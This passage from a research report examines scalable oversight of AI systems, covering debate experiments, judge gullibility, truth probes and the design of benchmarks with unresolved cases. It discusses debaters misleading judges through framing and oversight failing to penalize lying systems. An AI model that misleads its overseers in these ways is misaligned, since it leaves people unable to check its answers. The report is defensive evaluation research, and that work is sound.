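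The original debate proposal does not require anyone to know the answer in advance. The debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one. The researchers used known answers only in an experiment with images of handwritten digits. They told one AI player to argue for the correct digit and the other to argue for a wrong one, and each revealed pixels to a judge that could not see the whole image. With six pixels revealed, the judge's accuracy was 88.9% when the players chose the pixels, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random.

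### How experiments build in a known answer

Later experiments have continued to use questions with known answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) required topics with objectively verifiable answers. They explain that topics on which people hold strong beliefs, such as divisive political ones, often have no ground truth to measure accuracy against. A debate might change people's minds on such a topic, but that would not show that their judgement had improved.

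The study used 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research on them and then lost interest. People chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The study collected 507 human judgements across all its experiments.

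In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser that the researchers had assigned to one of the two statements, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks. Judging by the percentages, only 92 people took part in that experiment, and they started well below the 50% expected from guessing. If they had guessed at random the second time, their accuracy would have risen by about nine points on average. A separate group, who read the debates before discussing them with one another, provides better evidence. Its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion, though this result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

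AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Even a test that requires verifiable answers can include vague ones. Carro and colleagues sorted judges by their prior beliefs using the statement that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs". They counted this as true, but that depends on how complete a piece of tissue must be to count as an organ. They took their facts from reliable sources but did not have experts in each field check the statements.

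Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure, because training depends on whether a system would be rewarded more for telling the truth than for lying. A judge who believed whatever an AI system said would be very accurate on questions that current models can solve, since they usually choose to argue for the right answer, but would provide no oversight.

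Their measure, the agent score difference, compares two situations. In one, an AI system argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability of p(true). In the other, the system argues for the false answer, which the judge then gives a probability of p(false). The measure is:

agent score difference = ln p(true) − ln p(false)

If the judge believes the truthful system with a probability of 0.8 and the lying one with a probability of 0.6, the difference is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6), or about 0.29. The trusting judge would believe both completely, so the difference would be zero, which is correct because the system is not penalized for lying.

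Researchers have to know the truth to decide which probability to subtract from the other. For the King bullet, they could measure how much a judge believes a system arguing that Ray's rifle fired it and how much the judge believes one arguing that another gun did. They could calculate the gap between the two but couldn't tell whether it favours the truth. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that methods which do well on their benchmark may work that well only where ground truth is available.

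The two probabilities could still show that a judge is gullible. Suppose researchers decide at random which side a lone adviser argues for. The choice of side is then no evidence about the answer, so a sensible judge's two probabilities should add up to about 1 on average. If a judge typically gives 0.8 to whichever answer the adviser defends, the total is 1.6, and the judge is responding to persuasion. Researchers can't make this check in a debate where both sides speak at once, because the judge reads the same transcript either way.

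### Disputed by the public or disputed by experts

Some debate experiments use controversial questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge 121 factual claims. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses and bacteria less well than surgical masks. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% when a single adviser argued for a randomly assigned answer.

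Debate also improved judges' calibration, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, which is only slightly better than that, and 0.335 after sessions with one adviser, which is worse.

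These claims divide the public, but they are settled in the sense used here because experts checked each one against scientific articles. Rahman and colleagues also filtered out claims that no reliable source could verify and claims whose answers were likely to change over time. Both filters would tend to remove claims that experts still disputed.

The difference matters because debate works best when one side has evidence the other can't answer. On a settled claim, the debater defending the truth can cite the research that settled it. If experts disagree, both debaters may be able to cite sound studies accurately. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that a debater can mislead a judge by how they frame truthful evidence. A rule against false statements wouldn't prevent this, and the more skilful debater might win.

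A single adviser's arguments alone changed many judges' answers, more often when the adviser was right. When the adviser wrongly opposed a judge's correct first answer, only 49.3% of judges still had the right answer at the end. When the adviser correctly opposed a wrong answer, 74.7% of judges switched to the right one. With an unresolved case, researchers would see judges change their minds without knowing which changes were improvements.

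*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used questions for which neither the judge nor the debaters had a ground truth. Most were moral dilemmas, and others were contentious questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers could not calculate accuracy, so they recorded what each model tended to answer, then measured how often it won when arguing for or against that view.

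Models were more persuasive when they argued for the position they already favoured. The researchers see this as evidence that lying convincingly is hard. It is weaker evidence that debate finds the truth, because two systems can sincerely hold opposite views, and at least one will be wrong if the question has a single answer. The models also preferred to defend whatever position suited the judge's described personality, even when it conflicted with their own view.

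The researchers did find one bias without needing an answer key. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured whoever spoke second, though speaking order has nothing to do with the merits of a moral position.

Even here, the researchers discarded 155 of their 300 original questions because rewording them changed at least one model's answer. They needed stable views to study sincerity, but the discarded questions probably included many that were hardest for the models to decide.

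### A test with impossible questions

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some questions have no right answer. They mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give very high truth scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones, and scores in between to political claims.

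The researchers applied several easy-to-hard and unsupervised methods to Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, without letting it reason in writing. For some methods, they asked the model directly whether each claim was true. For others, they used a probe, a simple formula that calculates a truth score from the model's internal activity. They trained the easy-to-hard probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, and the unsupervised probes without labels.

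The first measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher truth score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Some methods scored above 0.8.

AUROC covers only the mathematics, so a second measure, relative confidence, compares the spread of the scores on the two kinds of question. If M stands for the mathematics scores and P for the political ones, it is:

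½ Var(M) / [½ Var(M) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of M − mean of P)²]

Var is the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average. To see what the results mean, suppose half the mathematics solutions score +1 and half score −1:

| Scores on the political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half +0.5, half −0.5 | 80% |
| Half +0.82, half −0.82 | 60% |
| Half +1, half −1 | 50% |
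| All +2 | 33% |

No easy-to-hard or unsupervised method reached 60%. If the political and mathematical scores had the same average, the spread of the political scores must have been at least 82% of the spread of the mathematical ones. In that case, the methods produced nearly as definite scores on what the law ought to say as on whether a sum was right.

The last row of the table shows why a low figure is ambiguous. A method that gives every political claim the same extreme score might be treating them all as true, or it might only have learned to tell politics from mathematics. One unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search, largely separated the two subjects. Another method, which repeatedly prompted the model with its own earlier true-or-false labels, failed more clearly. It classified the mathematical claims well but was overconfident about the political ones.

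How these methods were trained may explain part of the result. Contrast-consistent search looks for a pattern that gives a claim and its denial opposite scores, and its training rewards confident scores on every example. The easy-to-hard probe was trained only on statements that were definitely true or false. Neither method was trained to give any claim an intermediate score.

For comparison, the researchers trained another probe with the correct labels for the mathematics and a target halfway between true and false for the political claims. It performed well, so the model's internal activity contained enough information to treat the two kinds of question differently. This is some evidence for including unresolved cases in training data. However, the probe could have succeeded just by recognising which claims were political. Canavan and colleagues admit that the mixture is unrealistic, and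 a harder test would use settled and unresolved cases from the same subject.

The political claims are also only one kind of impossible question. Canavan and colleagues use them to stand in for questions too difficult or ambiguous for a model, including research questions it doesn't know enough to answer. But a research question may have a right answer, so overconfidence about political values doesn't prove that the same methods would be overconfident about a damaged bullet.

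### A judge who declines to decide

Defenders of debate can reply that a debate doesn't have to settle the question. Irving and colleagues recommend that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Suppose two debaters are asked who would win a long board game with perfect play, and they have only 100 moves to show it. Alice says the game will take too long to decide, then plays to delay the end while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her, and otherwise she has justified her answer.

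A debate about the King bullet could work the same way. Alice would say that the marks don't show which rifle fired it, and Bob would have to point to marks that do. The judge would only have to know whether Bob had found enough evidence, not which rifle fired the bullet. An unresolved case can meet this much weaker version of the third assumption.

It is hard to know whether debaters admit ignorance at the right times. Irving and colleagues say that developers would notice if debaters did it so often that debate became useless. But developers might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and didn't, if the opponent couldn't win by pointing this out. Cases with missing evidence would help measure this second failure. If experts have already spent hundreds of hours on the evidence without resolving the case, a confident verdict from a short debate is suspect unless the debaters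 found something the experts missed.

Judges could also use their own confidence to decide when to stop. Carro and colleagues tested this in their 2026 study by discarding judgements below a certain level of confidence. Accuracy after the debates rose from 61.3% for all judgements to 75.0% for those made with at least 85% confidence, which were just over a quarter of the total. Confident judgements were therefore more likely to be right, but the judges who made them were still overconfident, since their accuracy should have been at least 85%.

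Other evidence suggests that people would decline too rarely. In one experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who checked an AI system's answers through online research became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. People can also feel unsure simply because they don't know the subject, so low confidence doesn't show whether a case is unresolved or just hard.

A format other than standard debate might make it easier to leave a question open. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had AI systems examine the evidence together and either agree or identify the crux of their dispute. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. On an unresolved case, a clear statement of the crux might be the most useful result, because it could show people what evidence to look for. But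 Jiang and colleagues scored judges on whether they identified the truth, so these figures don't show how often the systems would correctly leave a question open.

Pressure to agree can make judges less accurate. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, panels of three AI judges discussed some debates. Discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus, and hardly changed it when they could continue to disagree. All the judges were copies of one model, so mixed panels might behave differently, but the result is a reason to let overseers report disagreement.

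For the reply to succeed, judges would have to leave most missing-evidence cases open while still deciding most settled ones that look equally hard. Results would support the reply if a judge left open 80 of 100 missing-evidence cases but only 20 of 100 comparable settled ones. If the judge left open 80 of each, that would merely show caution. Frequent confident verdicts on missing-evidence cases would count against the reply, especially if the judge reversed them when the debaters swapped sides.

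If debaters on an open scientific question produced a proof or other evidence that people could check, a definite verdict would count in the reply's favour. On a question of values, the judge should be able to say which standards lead to which conclusions without having to choose a winner.

### Whether skill on settled cases carries over

Cotra makes a different argument for testing on settled cases. If the same tools help people at several levels of ability and in several subjects, she sees no particular reason why the tools would stop working once a model is slightly better than the best experts. Researchers could then do most of their work while an answer key still exists.

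This is most convincing for questions that nobody has answered yet. A mathematician who can check a strong student's proof with AI help might well be able to check a new proof the same way. With the King bullet, the problem is the damaged marks rather than a shortage of ability. Skill may help an overseer recognise that the marks are too damaged, but practice on bullets with clear marks doesn't obviously teach this, because every such case ends with an answer. Even perfect skill on factual questions would not show an overseer which standard to use on questions of value.

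Even among settled tasks, a method that works on one doesn't always work on another. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could check. The stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, a second copy of that model criticised or endorsed the answer, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

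In the three successful pairs, the critic told right answers from wrong ones better than the judge did, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's view without checking it. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on debate. Testing for the first condition requires an answer key, so overseers could not do it on unresolved cases. The second condition is also hard to meet on those cases, since the judge may be unable to check the decisive claim. The researchers say it is a hypothesis that their findings extend to less verifiable subjects, and with only five pairs, the explanation is tentative even for programming and logic.

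Delayed scoring could test the claim that skill carries over to open questions. The results would support the claim if judges who used the method were right more often than similar judges who didn't, by about the same margin as on settled questions. They would weaken it if the advantage disappeared, or if the judges became more confident without becoming more accurate.

When evidence is permanently lost, researchers could test whether judges trained on settled cases become less certain as the evidence gets worse. They could start with constructed cases, such as bullets fired from known guns, and damage the evidence step by step. If the judges' accuracy fell towards chance while their confidence stayed high, researchers would have good reason to distrust their confidence about the King bullet. If accuracy and confidence fell together, that would be encouraging, but only for damage similar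 to what the researchers had tested.

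## How would a test set with unresolved cases be built and reported?

Suppose a crime laboratory wants to test an AI system that compares bullets, and to include comparisons its own examiners can't resolve. The laboratory has to choose the cases, organise the investigation, decide which answers to accept and update the test as methods improve. Benchmark builders have tried most of these steps separately, but combining them is a proposal that rests partly on inference.

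| Step | What builders have tried | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Draw cases before anyone knows the outcome | Sampling cases before people label them | Using such a sample to find unresolved cases |
| Fix the panel, the evidence and a stopping rule | Written rules, qualification tests and a planned round of discussion | Protection against interest groups |
| Keep every first-round label | Publishing the labels and rechecking results with them | Nothing |
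| Record why the case stayed open | Tags for the source of uncertainty | Asking each expert privately, before any discussion |
| List acceptable answers | Scoring abstention on unanswerable questions | Scoring it on cases that experts investigated and left open |
| Set a rule for reopening cases | Letting AI systems challenge the answer key with evidence | Applying this to cases marked unresolved |

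### Drawing cases before anyone knows the outcome

The laboratory should take cases as they arrive, for example every bullet comparison from one year, and investigate them all in the same way. The settled and unresolved cases then come from the same source, and the laboratory also learns how common unresolved cases are. Famous unresolved cases, such as the King bullet, are the easiest to collect, but an AI system may have been trained on reports that the tests on that bullet were inconclusive, and could repeat this without comparing any marks.

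Finding unresolved cases takes a lot of work, because most cases will turn out to be settled. In the sleep staging study described earlier, 16% of the recording windows were still unresolved after review. The table below uses that rate to estimate how many cases a builder would have to draw. It also gives the margin of error, 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/n) for n unresolved cases, if a system labels 80% of them unsettled.

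| Unresolved cases in the test | Margin of error | Cases to draw |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 points | 375 |
| 240 | 5 points | 1,500 |
| 960 | 2.5 points | 6,000 |

Some existing tests are far smaller. *MARO* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, used only ten unanswerable questions. One system declined all ten, but with so few questions, its true rate of declining them could be as low as 69%.

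The margins are also accurate only if the cases are independent, and 60 bullets from the same pistol would not be. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) addressed this problem in a study of AI agents that handle airline and retail customer requests. The agents attempted each of 90 tasks 24 times, giving 2,160 conversations. Conversations about the same task tend to go the same way, so Im treated each task as one unit when calculating the margins of error.

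A builder can save work by investigating doubtful cases at a higher rate than others. Im divided the conversations into groups, partly by how automatic scoring methods had disagreed about them, sampled 120 for people to label, and weighted each one so that the sample represented all 2,160. The laboratory could similarly investigate all 100 comparisons that a quick screening marked as doubtful, plus 100 of the other 900. Each comparison sampled from the 900 would count nine times when estimating how common unresolved cases are.

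### Fixing the panel, the evidence and the stopping rule

Before the work begins, the laboratory should decide who will examine the cases, what they will see and when they will stop. Otherwise it could keep adding examiners until someone disagreed, or prolong a discussion until everyone gave in.

Im's study followed a written procedure:

1. Two annotators practised on one conversation, then froze the labelling rules.
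2. Each labelled all 120 conversations alone, without seeing the automatic scores. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, complied with company policy and made the right decision about changing the customer's records.
3. They agreed on policy compliance only 65% of the time. As the procedure allowed, they held one meeting to clarify the rule and then relabelled that question independently.
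4. They still disagreed about something in 62 of the 120 conversations, which came to 80 of the 360 labels. They settled these in a meeting and wrote a justification for each final label.

The clarified rule was to judge the final outcome and ignore mistakes that the agent had corrected. The annotators' agreement on policy compliance rose to 74%, but two standard corrections for chance agreement leave it unclear how much closer their judgements came. Cohen's kappa fell from 0.32 to 0.31, while Gwet's AC1 rose from 0.32 to 0.60. Im explains that both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which increases the amount of agreement that kappa attributes to chance.

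The two annotators could have left cases unresolved, but they settled all 80 disputes. Perhaps every dispute had an answer, since they could consult the company's policy. But the annotators were Im and a colleague at the same company, so they may have found it unusually easy to agree. The sleep technologists left 37% of their disputes open.

The laboratory could use a better stopping rule than agreement in a meeting. Five examiners would label each case alone, exchange written reasons once, and then record a final label privately. A case would be settled if at least four chose the same definite answer. Requiring all five would let a single examiner keep any case open.

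Interest groups could exploit the panel in the same way. Tobacco companies spent decades funding research and publicity that made the harms of smoking look uncertain. If a test builder had put the companies' scientists on a panel, the test might have listed whether smoking causes lung cancer as unresolved. Developers would then have had a reason to train AI systems to present it that way.

The best defence against manufactured disputes is to publish the criteria for joining the panel before choosing cases or people. The criteria should concern training, experience and accuracy on cases with known answers, not the conclusions a candidate has reached. The builder can then pick the panel at random from everyone who qualifies and ask members to declare their financial interests. If a dispute disappears when a reader excludes members with a stake in the answer, it may be manufactured.

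Some benchmark builders already check annotators' competence. *SAFETUTORS*, a safety benchmark for AI tutors (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), required annotators to answer at least eight of ten test questions correctly, and nine of the 33 recruited crowdworkers failed. *DeepFact*, the fact-checking study mentioned earlier, hid claims with known answers among those that experts had to check. The hidden claims made up a quarter of the total, and the experts knew that their full pay depended on passing such tests.

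These checks would catch careless or unqualified panel members. They might not stop a well-funded group whose competent experts give sound answers on every question except the one that matters to the group. They also can't show who is qualified to choose between values. For a dispute like the one between the psychiatrists, the builder can only say whose standards the panel represents.

### Keeping every first-round label

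Im kept the original labels alongside the final ones, so Im could test whether the adjudication meeting had affected the results. The study compared four automatic ways of scoring the agents, such as asking a language model to judge the conversation or comparing the customer database with the correct final state. When Im repeated the comparison using only the 280 labels the annotators had independently agreed on, the main results held for handling requests and changing records. The order of the four methods changed on policy compliance, so Im doesn't rank them there.

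First-round labels also help in choosing comparison cases later. If examiners disagreed about a bullet at first but agreed after exchanging reasons, it is a hard case with an answer. A system that calls every difficult-looking bullet unsettled will get such cases wrong.

### Recording why the case stayed open

Hazra and colleagues' benchmark contains questions that could lead an AI tutor to cause a particular kind of harm, such as giving away an answer when the student should be working it out. Reviewers checked 1,500 items in stages. For 57 of them, undergraduates had judged the question realistic and scientifically sound, but doctoral students thought it did not fit its assigned type of harm. In one of the paper's examples of a poor fit, a bored student asks to talk about something else. The item was meant to test for harm to motivation, but the reviewer thought it belonged under unproductive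 behaviour.

A senior researcher went through the 57 items, removed 21 that had missed their intended target, and kept the other 36 with a "cross-category" flag. The flag lets readers calculate scores with and without those items. But one person decided which items were faulty and which were ambiguous, and someone else might have divided them differently. Publishing the 21 removed items, with the reasons for removing them, would let others check the removals.

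For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, confirmed 668 as correct and repaired 1,143. They could not establish whether the remaining 689 were valid, so they released those as a separate set and labelled each question with the source of the uncertainty and the expertise needed to resolve it.

Zhai and colleagues included a question in the set of 689 if resolving it would require unusual assumptions, an authoritative outside reference, knowledge beyond the scope of their checks, or settling a disagreement among experts. Only the disagreements come close to the definition of an unresolved case used here, so the set is not a ready-made collection of such cases. A question that needs a specialist who wasn't on the team, for example, may be easy for that specialist.

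The laboratory's record should therefore state what the panel did and which of the four reasons given earlier applies: missing evidence, an answer nobody has found yet, a vague question or different standards. Each examiner should give a reason privately before the discussion, not afterwards as in the crowdworker study. If examiners give different reasons, the record should include them all.

### Deciding which answers to accept

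For a damaged bullet, the laboratory should accept an answer that calls the marks inconclusive and explains why, whether or not it gives a probability. The case record should also list facts that the panel established, such as the bullet's calibre.

Graders also need a clear rule for when a reply counts as "unsettled". One system in *MARO* never gave a plain refusal. When the reports didn't contain the answer, it usually acknowledged the gap and supplied related information. Counting such replies as abstentions makes the system look cautious, while counting them as answers makes it look overconfident. An AI judge agreed with people about whether a reply was a refusal in only 45 of 80 cases, while a set of simple rules agreed in 67.

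*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets and used an AI judge to identify abstentions. On a sample labelled by people, the judge was right 88% of the time. Errors at that rate can distort results. Suppose a system answers "unsettled" on 90% of unresolved cases and 10% of settled ones. If the judge misreads 12% of both kinds of reply, the apparent rates will be about 80% and 20%. People should therefore check a sample of the grading and report how often it was wrong.

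A system may also say "I don't know" because it can't solve a problem that experts can. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that recognising an unanswerable question requires a different signal from predicting whether the model's own answer is wrong. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that *AbstentionBench* has no separate category for questions that have an answer but are too hard for the model. The model trained in that study also abstains on such questions.

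If a model answers only "I can't tell", its user won't know whether to consult an expert or accept that no expert can help. The laboratory should therefore count that answer separately from "the marks are too damaged for anyone to tell", and give full credit on an unresolved case only for the second. If a system gives a definite answer and points to marks that the panel missed, the laboratory should send the case back to the examiners before scoring the answer as wrong.

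### Pairing unresolved cases with settled ones

If a test contained only unresolved cases, a system could get a perfect score by calling everything unsettled. Pairing each one with a similar settled case prevents this. The builder can then calculate:

difference = share of unresolved cases called unsettled − share of settled cases called unsettled

A system that answers "unsettled" on 90% of the unresolved cases and 10% of the settled ones scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. One that answers "unsettled" on every case scores 1 − 1 = 0. The margin of error on the 0.8 would be about 0.11 with 60 pairs and about 0.05 with 240.

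Tests of abstention already mix answerable and unanswerable questions, but they use other measures. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses the harmonic mean of accuracy on the two kinds of question:

2 × A × U / (A + U)

Here A is the share of answerable questions the model answers correctly, and U is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall, which equals U, but also report F1, which combines recall with the share of abstentions that were appropriate.

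The table compares these measures on a test with equal numbers of settled and unresolved cases, assuming that every definite answer a system gives to a settled case is right.

| System | Calls unresolved cases unsettled | Calls settled cases unsettled | Difference | Harmonic mean | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually tells them apart | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Always hedges | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
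| Never hedges | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedges at random, half the time | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The difference is the only score that is zero for all three systems that can't tell settled cases from unresolved ones. But it doesn't measure whether a system's definite answers are right. A system could score 0.8 while naming the wrong gun in every settled case it answered, so the laboratory also has to report accuracy on settled cases.

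The cases in each pair must also be similar enough that a system can't tell them apart by a superficial feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models, all from 2025 or earlier, did best on questions with no known answer and were nearly perfect on one set of them. But such questions may be easy to recognise from their wording, whereas a bullet that experts studied for 20 hours without success can look much like one they identified.

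*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) made close pairs by removing a single example from a solvable language puzzle, which left too little information to solve it. The laboratory could construct similar cases by firing bullets from known guns and withholding scans of the area with the clearest marks. Examiners would have to confirm that the remaining scans weren't enough. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) included a comparable check, in which people judged whether questions were answerable.

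Real unresolved cases are harder to pair, because nobody can restore the missing marks to make a settled version. The laboratory could match them with settled cases of the same calibre, with similar damage and, where possible, the same kind of first-round disagreement. It could then train a simple program to use details such as photo quality or file length to guess which case in each pair is unresolved. If the program does much better than chance, a system under test could use the same clues, and the laboratory should find better matches.

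### Reopening cases

The answer key will go out of date as evidence and methods improve. Researchers at Duke University, Amazon and Boston University tried a method called audit-then-score in *DeepFact*, which lets AI systems challenge the key before they are scored. Experts first label claims from AI-written research reports and give their reasons. When a system disagrees with a label, it must submit evidence. An auditor compares this evidence with the existing reasons and changes the key if the new evidence is stronger. The researchers then score the system against the revised key.

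Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* calls this turning ground truth into a process. In this report's terms, the answer key changes but the ground truth does not.

The researchers measured the method's accuracy on 143 hidden claims with known answers. Experts working alone labelled 60.8% of them correctly. After three rounds of auditing challenges from increasingly capable AI systems, their accuracy was 90.9%.

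Part of the gain may have come from experts becoming more suspicious, or from looking at the same claims repeatedly. The researchers had inserted errors into 120 of the 143 hidden claims, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The figures also aren't direct evidence about unresolved cases, since every hidden claim had a known answer.

The first round of audits shows how challenges can help and mislead experts:

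| Expert at first | AI system | Claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

Experts usually accepted a good correction, but they also abandoned a correct answer in four of the 23 cases where the system was wrong. When the expert and the system were both wrong, the audit never helped. A laboratory that re-examines only challenged cases would miss errors that its examiners and the AI system share, so it should also re-examine a random sample of unchallenged cases.

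Auditing takes less expert time than creating the original labels. The whole benchmark took more than 400 expert hours, and the three audit rounds accounted for about a third of the experts' time on the test set. The researchers calculated that final accuracy would have been 89.5% if they had audited a random three-quarters of the disagreements, and 85.3% if they had audited a random half. They plan to have AI auditors handle most future updates, with experts checking the key again whenever changes affect more than 5% of its labels.

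The laboratory needs stricter grounds for reopening unresolved cases. A persuasive argument about the same marks shouldn't be enough, because the examiners have already discussed them. The laboratory could require new physical evidence, a method that works on constructed cases, or a specific mark that the panel overlooked. Examiners should then review the case without knowing which system raised the challenge. The laboratory should also number each version of the answer key and state which one a score refers to, as *DeepFact* does.

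Cases should be able to move from settled to unresolved as well as the reverse, since a challenge might show that a settled case is still open. *DeepFact* allows this because "inconclusive" is one of its labels. When scoring systems, however, *DeepFact* combines "inconclusive" with "contradictory" as "unsupported", so a system that calls an open claim false gets full credit. A test with unresolved cases has to score the two labels separately.

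### A sample record and results table

This is an illustration of a case record. The case and all its details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did this pistol fire the bullet found in the wall? |
| Does one right answer exist? | Yes |
| Date of selection | 2 February 2026, before anyone examined the bullet |
| Evidence available to the panel | The bullet, 12 test shots and 3D scans, but no police file |
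| Panel | Five examiners, chosen at random from those who met the published criteria |
| Stopping rule | Labels made alone, one exchange of written reasons, private final labels, and no more than 20 hours of work in total |
| First-round labels | Same gun: 1. Different guns: 1. Inconclusive: 3 |
| Final labels | Same gun: 0. Different guns: 1. Inconclusive: 4 |
| Status | Unresolved as of 30 June 2026 |
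| Why it stayed open | Impact damage removed most of the marks (all five examiners). One also says that laboratories apply different standards for ruling out a gun |
| Facts the panel established | The bullet is 9 mm calibre |
| Acceptable answer | The marks don't decide the matter because of the damage. A probability is optional |
| Unacceptable answers | A firm conclusion without new evidence, the wrong calibre, or invented test results |
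| Paired case | A settled comparison with the same pistol model and similar damage |
| Grounds for reopening | Another bullet from the same shooting, a method that works on constructed cases with similar damage, or a mark the panel overlooked |
| Version of the answer key | 1.0 |

The figures in the results table below are also invented for illustration. The table covers 240 cases of each kind and, as forensic researchers recommend, includes every type of answer.

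| Kind of case | "Same gun" | "Different guns" | "Unsettled" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled: same gun | 106 | 2 | 12 | 120 |
| Settled: different guns | 3 | 105 | 12 | 120 |
| Constructed: same gun | 70 | 8 | 42 | 120 |
| Constructed: different guns | 6 | 54 | 60 | 120 |
| Unresolved | 14 | 34 | 192 | 240 |

The system answered 211 of the 240 settled cases correctly (88%) and called 24 of them unsettled (10%). It called 192 of the 240 unresolved cases unsettled (80%), so the difference between the two "unsettled" rates is 70 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Suppose graders also checked the explanations for those 192 answers and accepted 150. The system would then have given a fully acceptable answer to 62.5% of the unresolved cases.

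The constructed cases show how reliable the system is when the marks are poor but the laboratory knows the truth. The system gave 138 definite answers on these cases and got 124 of them (90%) right. That rate would apply to the unresolved cases only if their marks were similarly damaged.

The table has no overall score, because combining the rows would hide what the system did on each kind of case. Nobody can tell whether the 48 definite answers to unresolved cases are right about the gun. Examiners should still read the system's reasons for those answers, in case it detected a mark that the panel missed.
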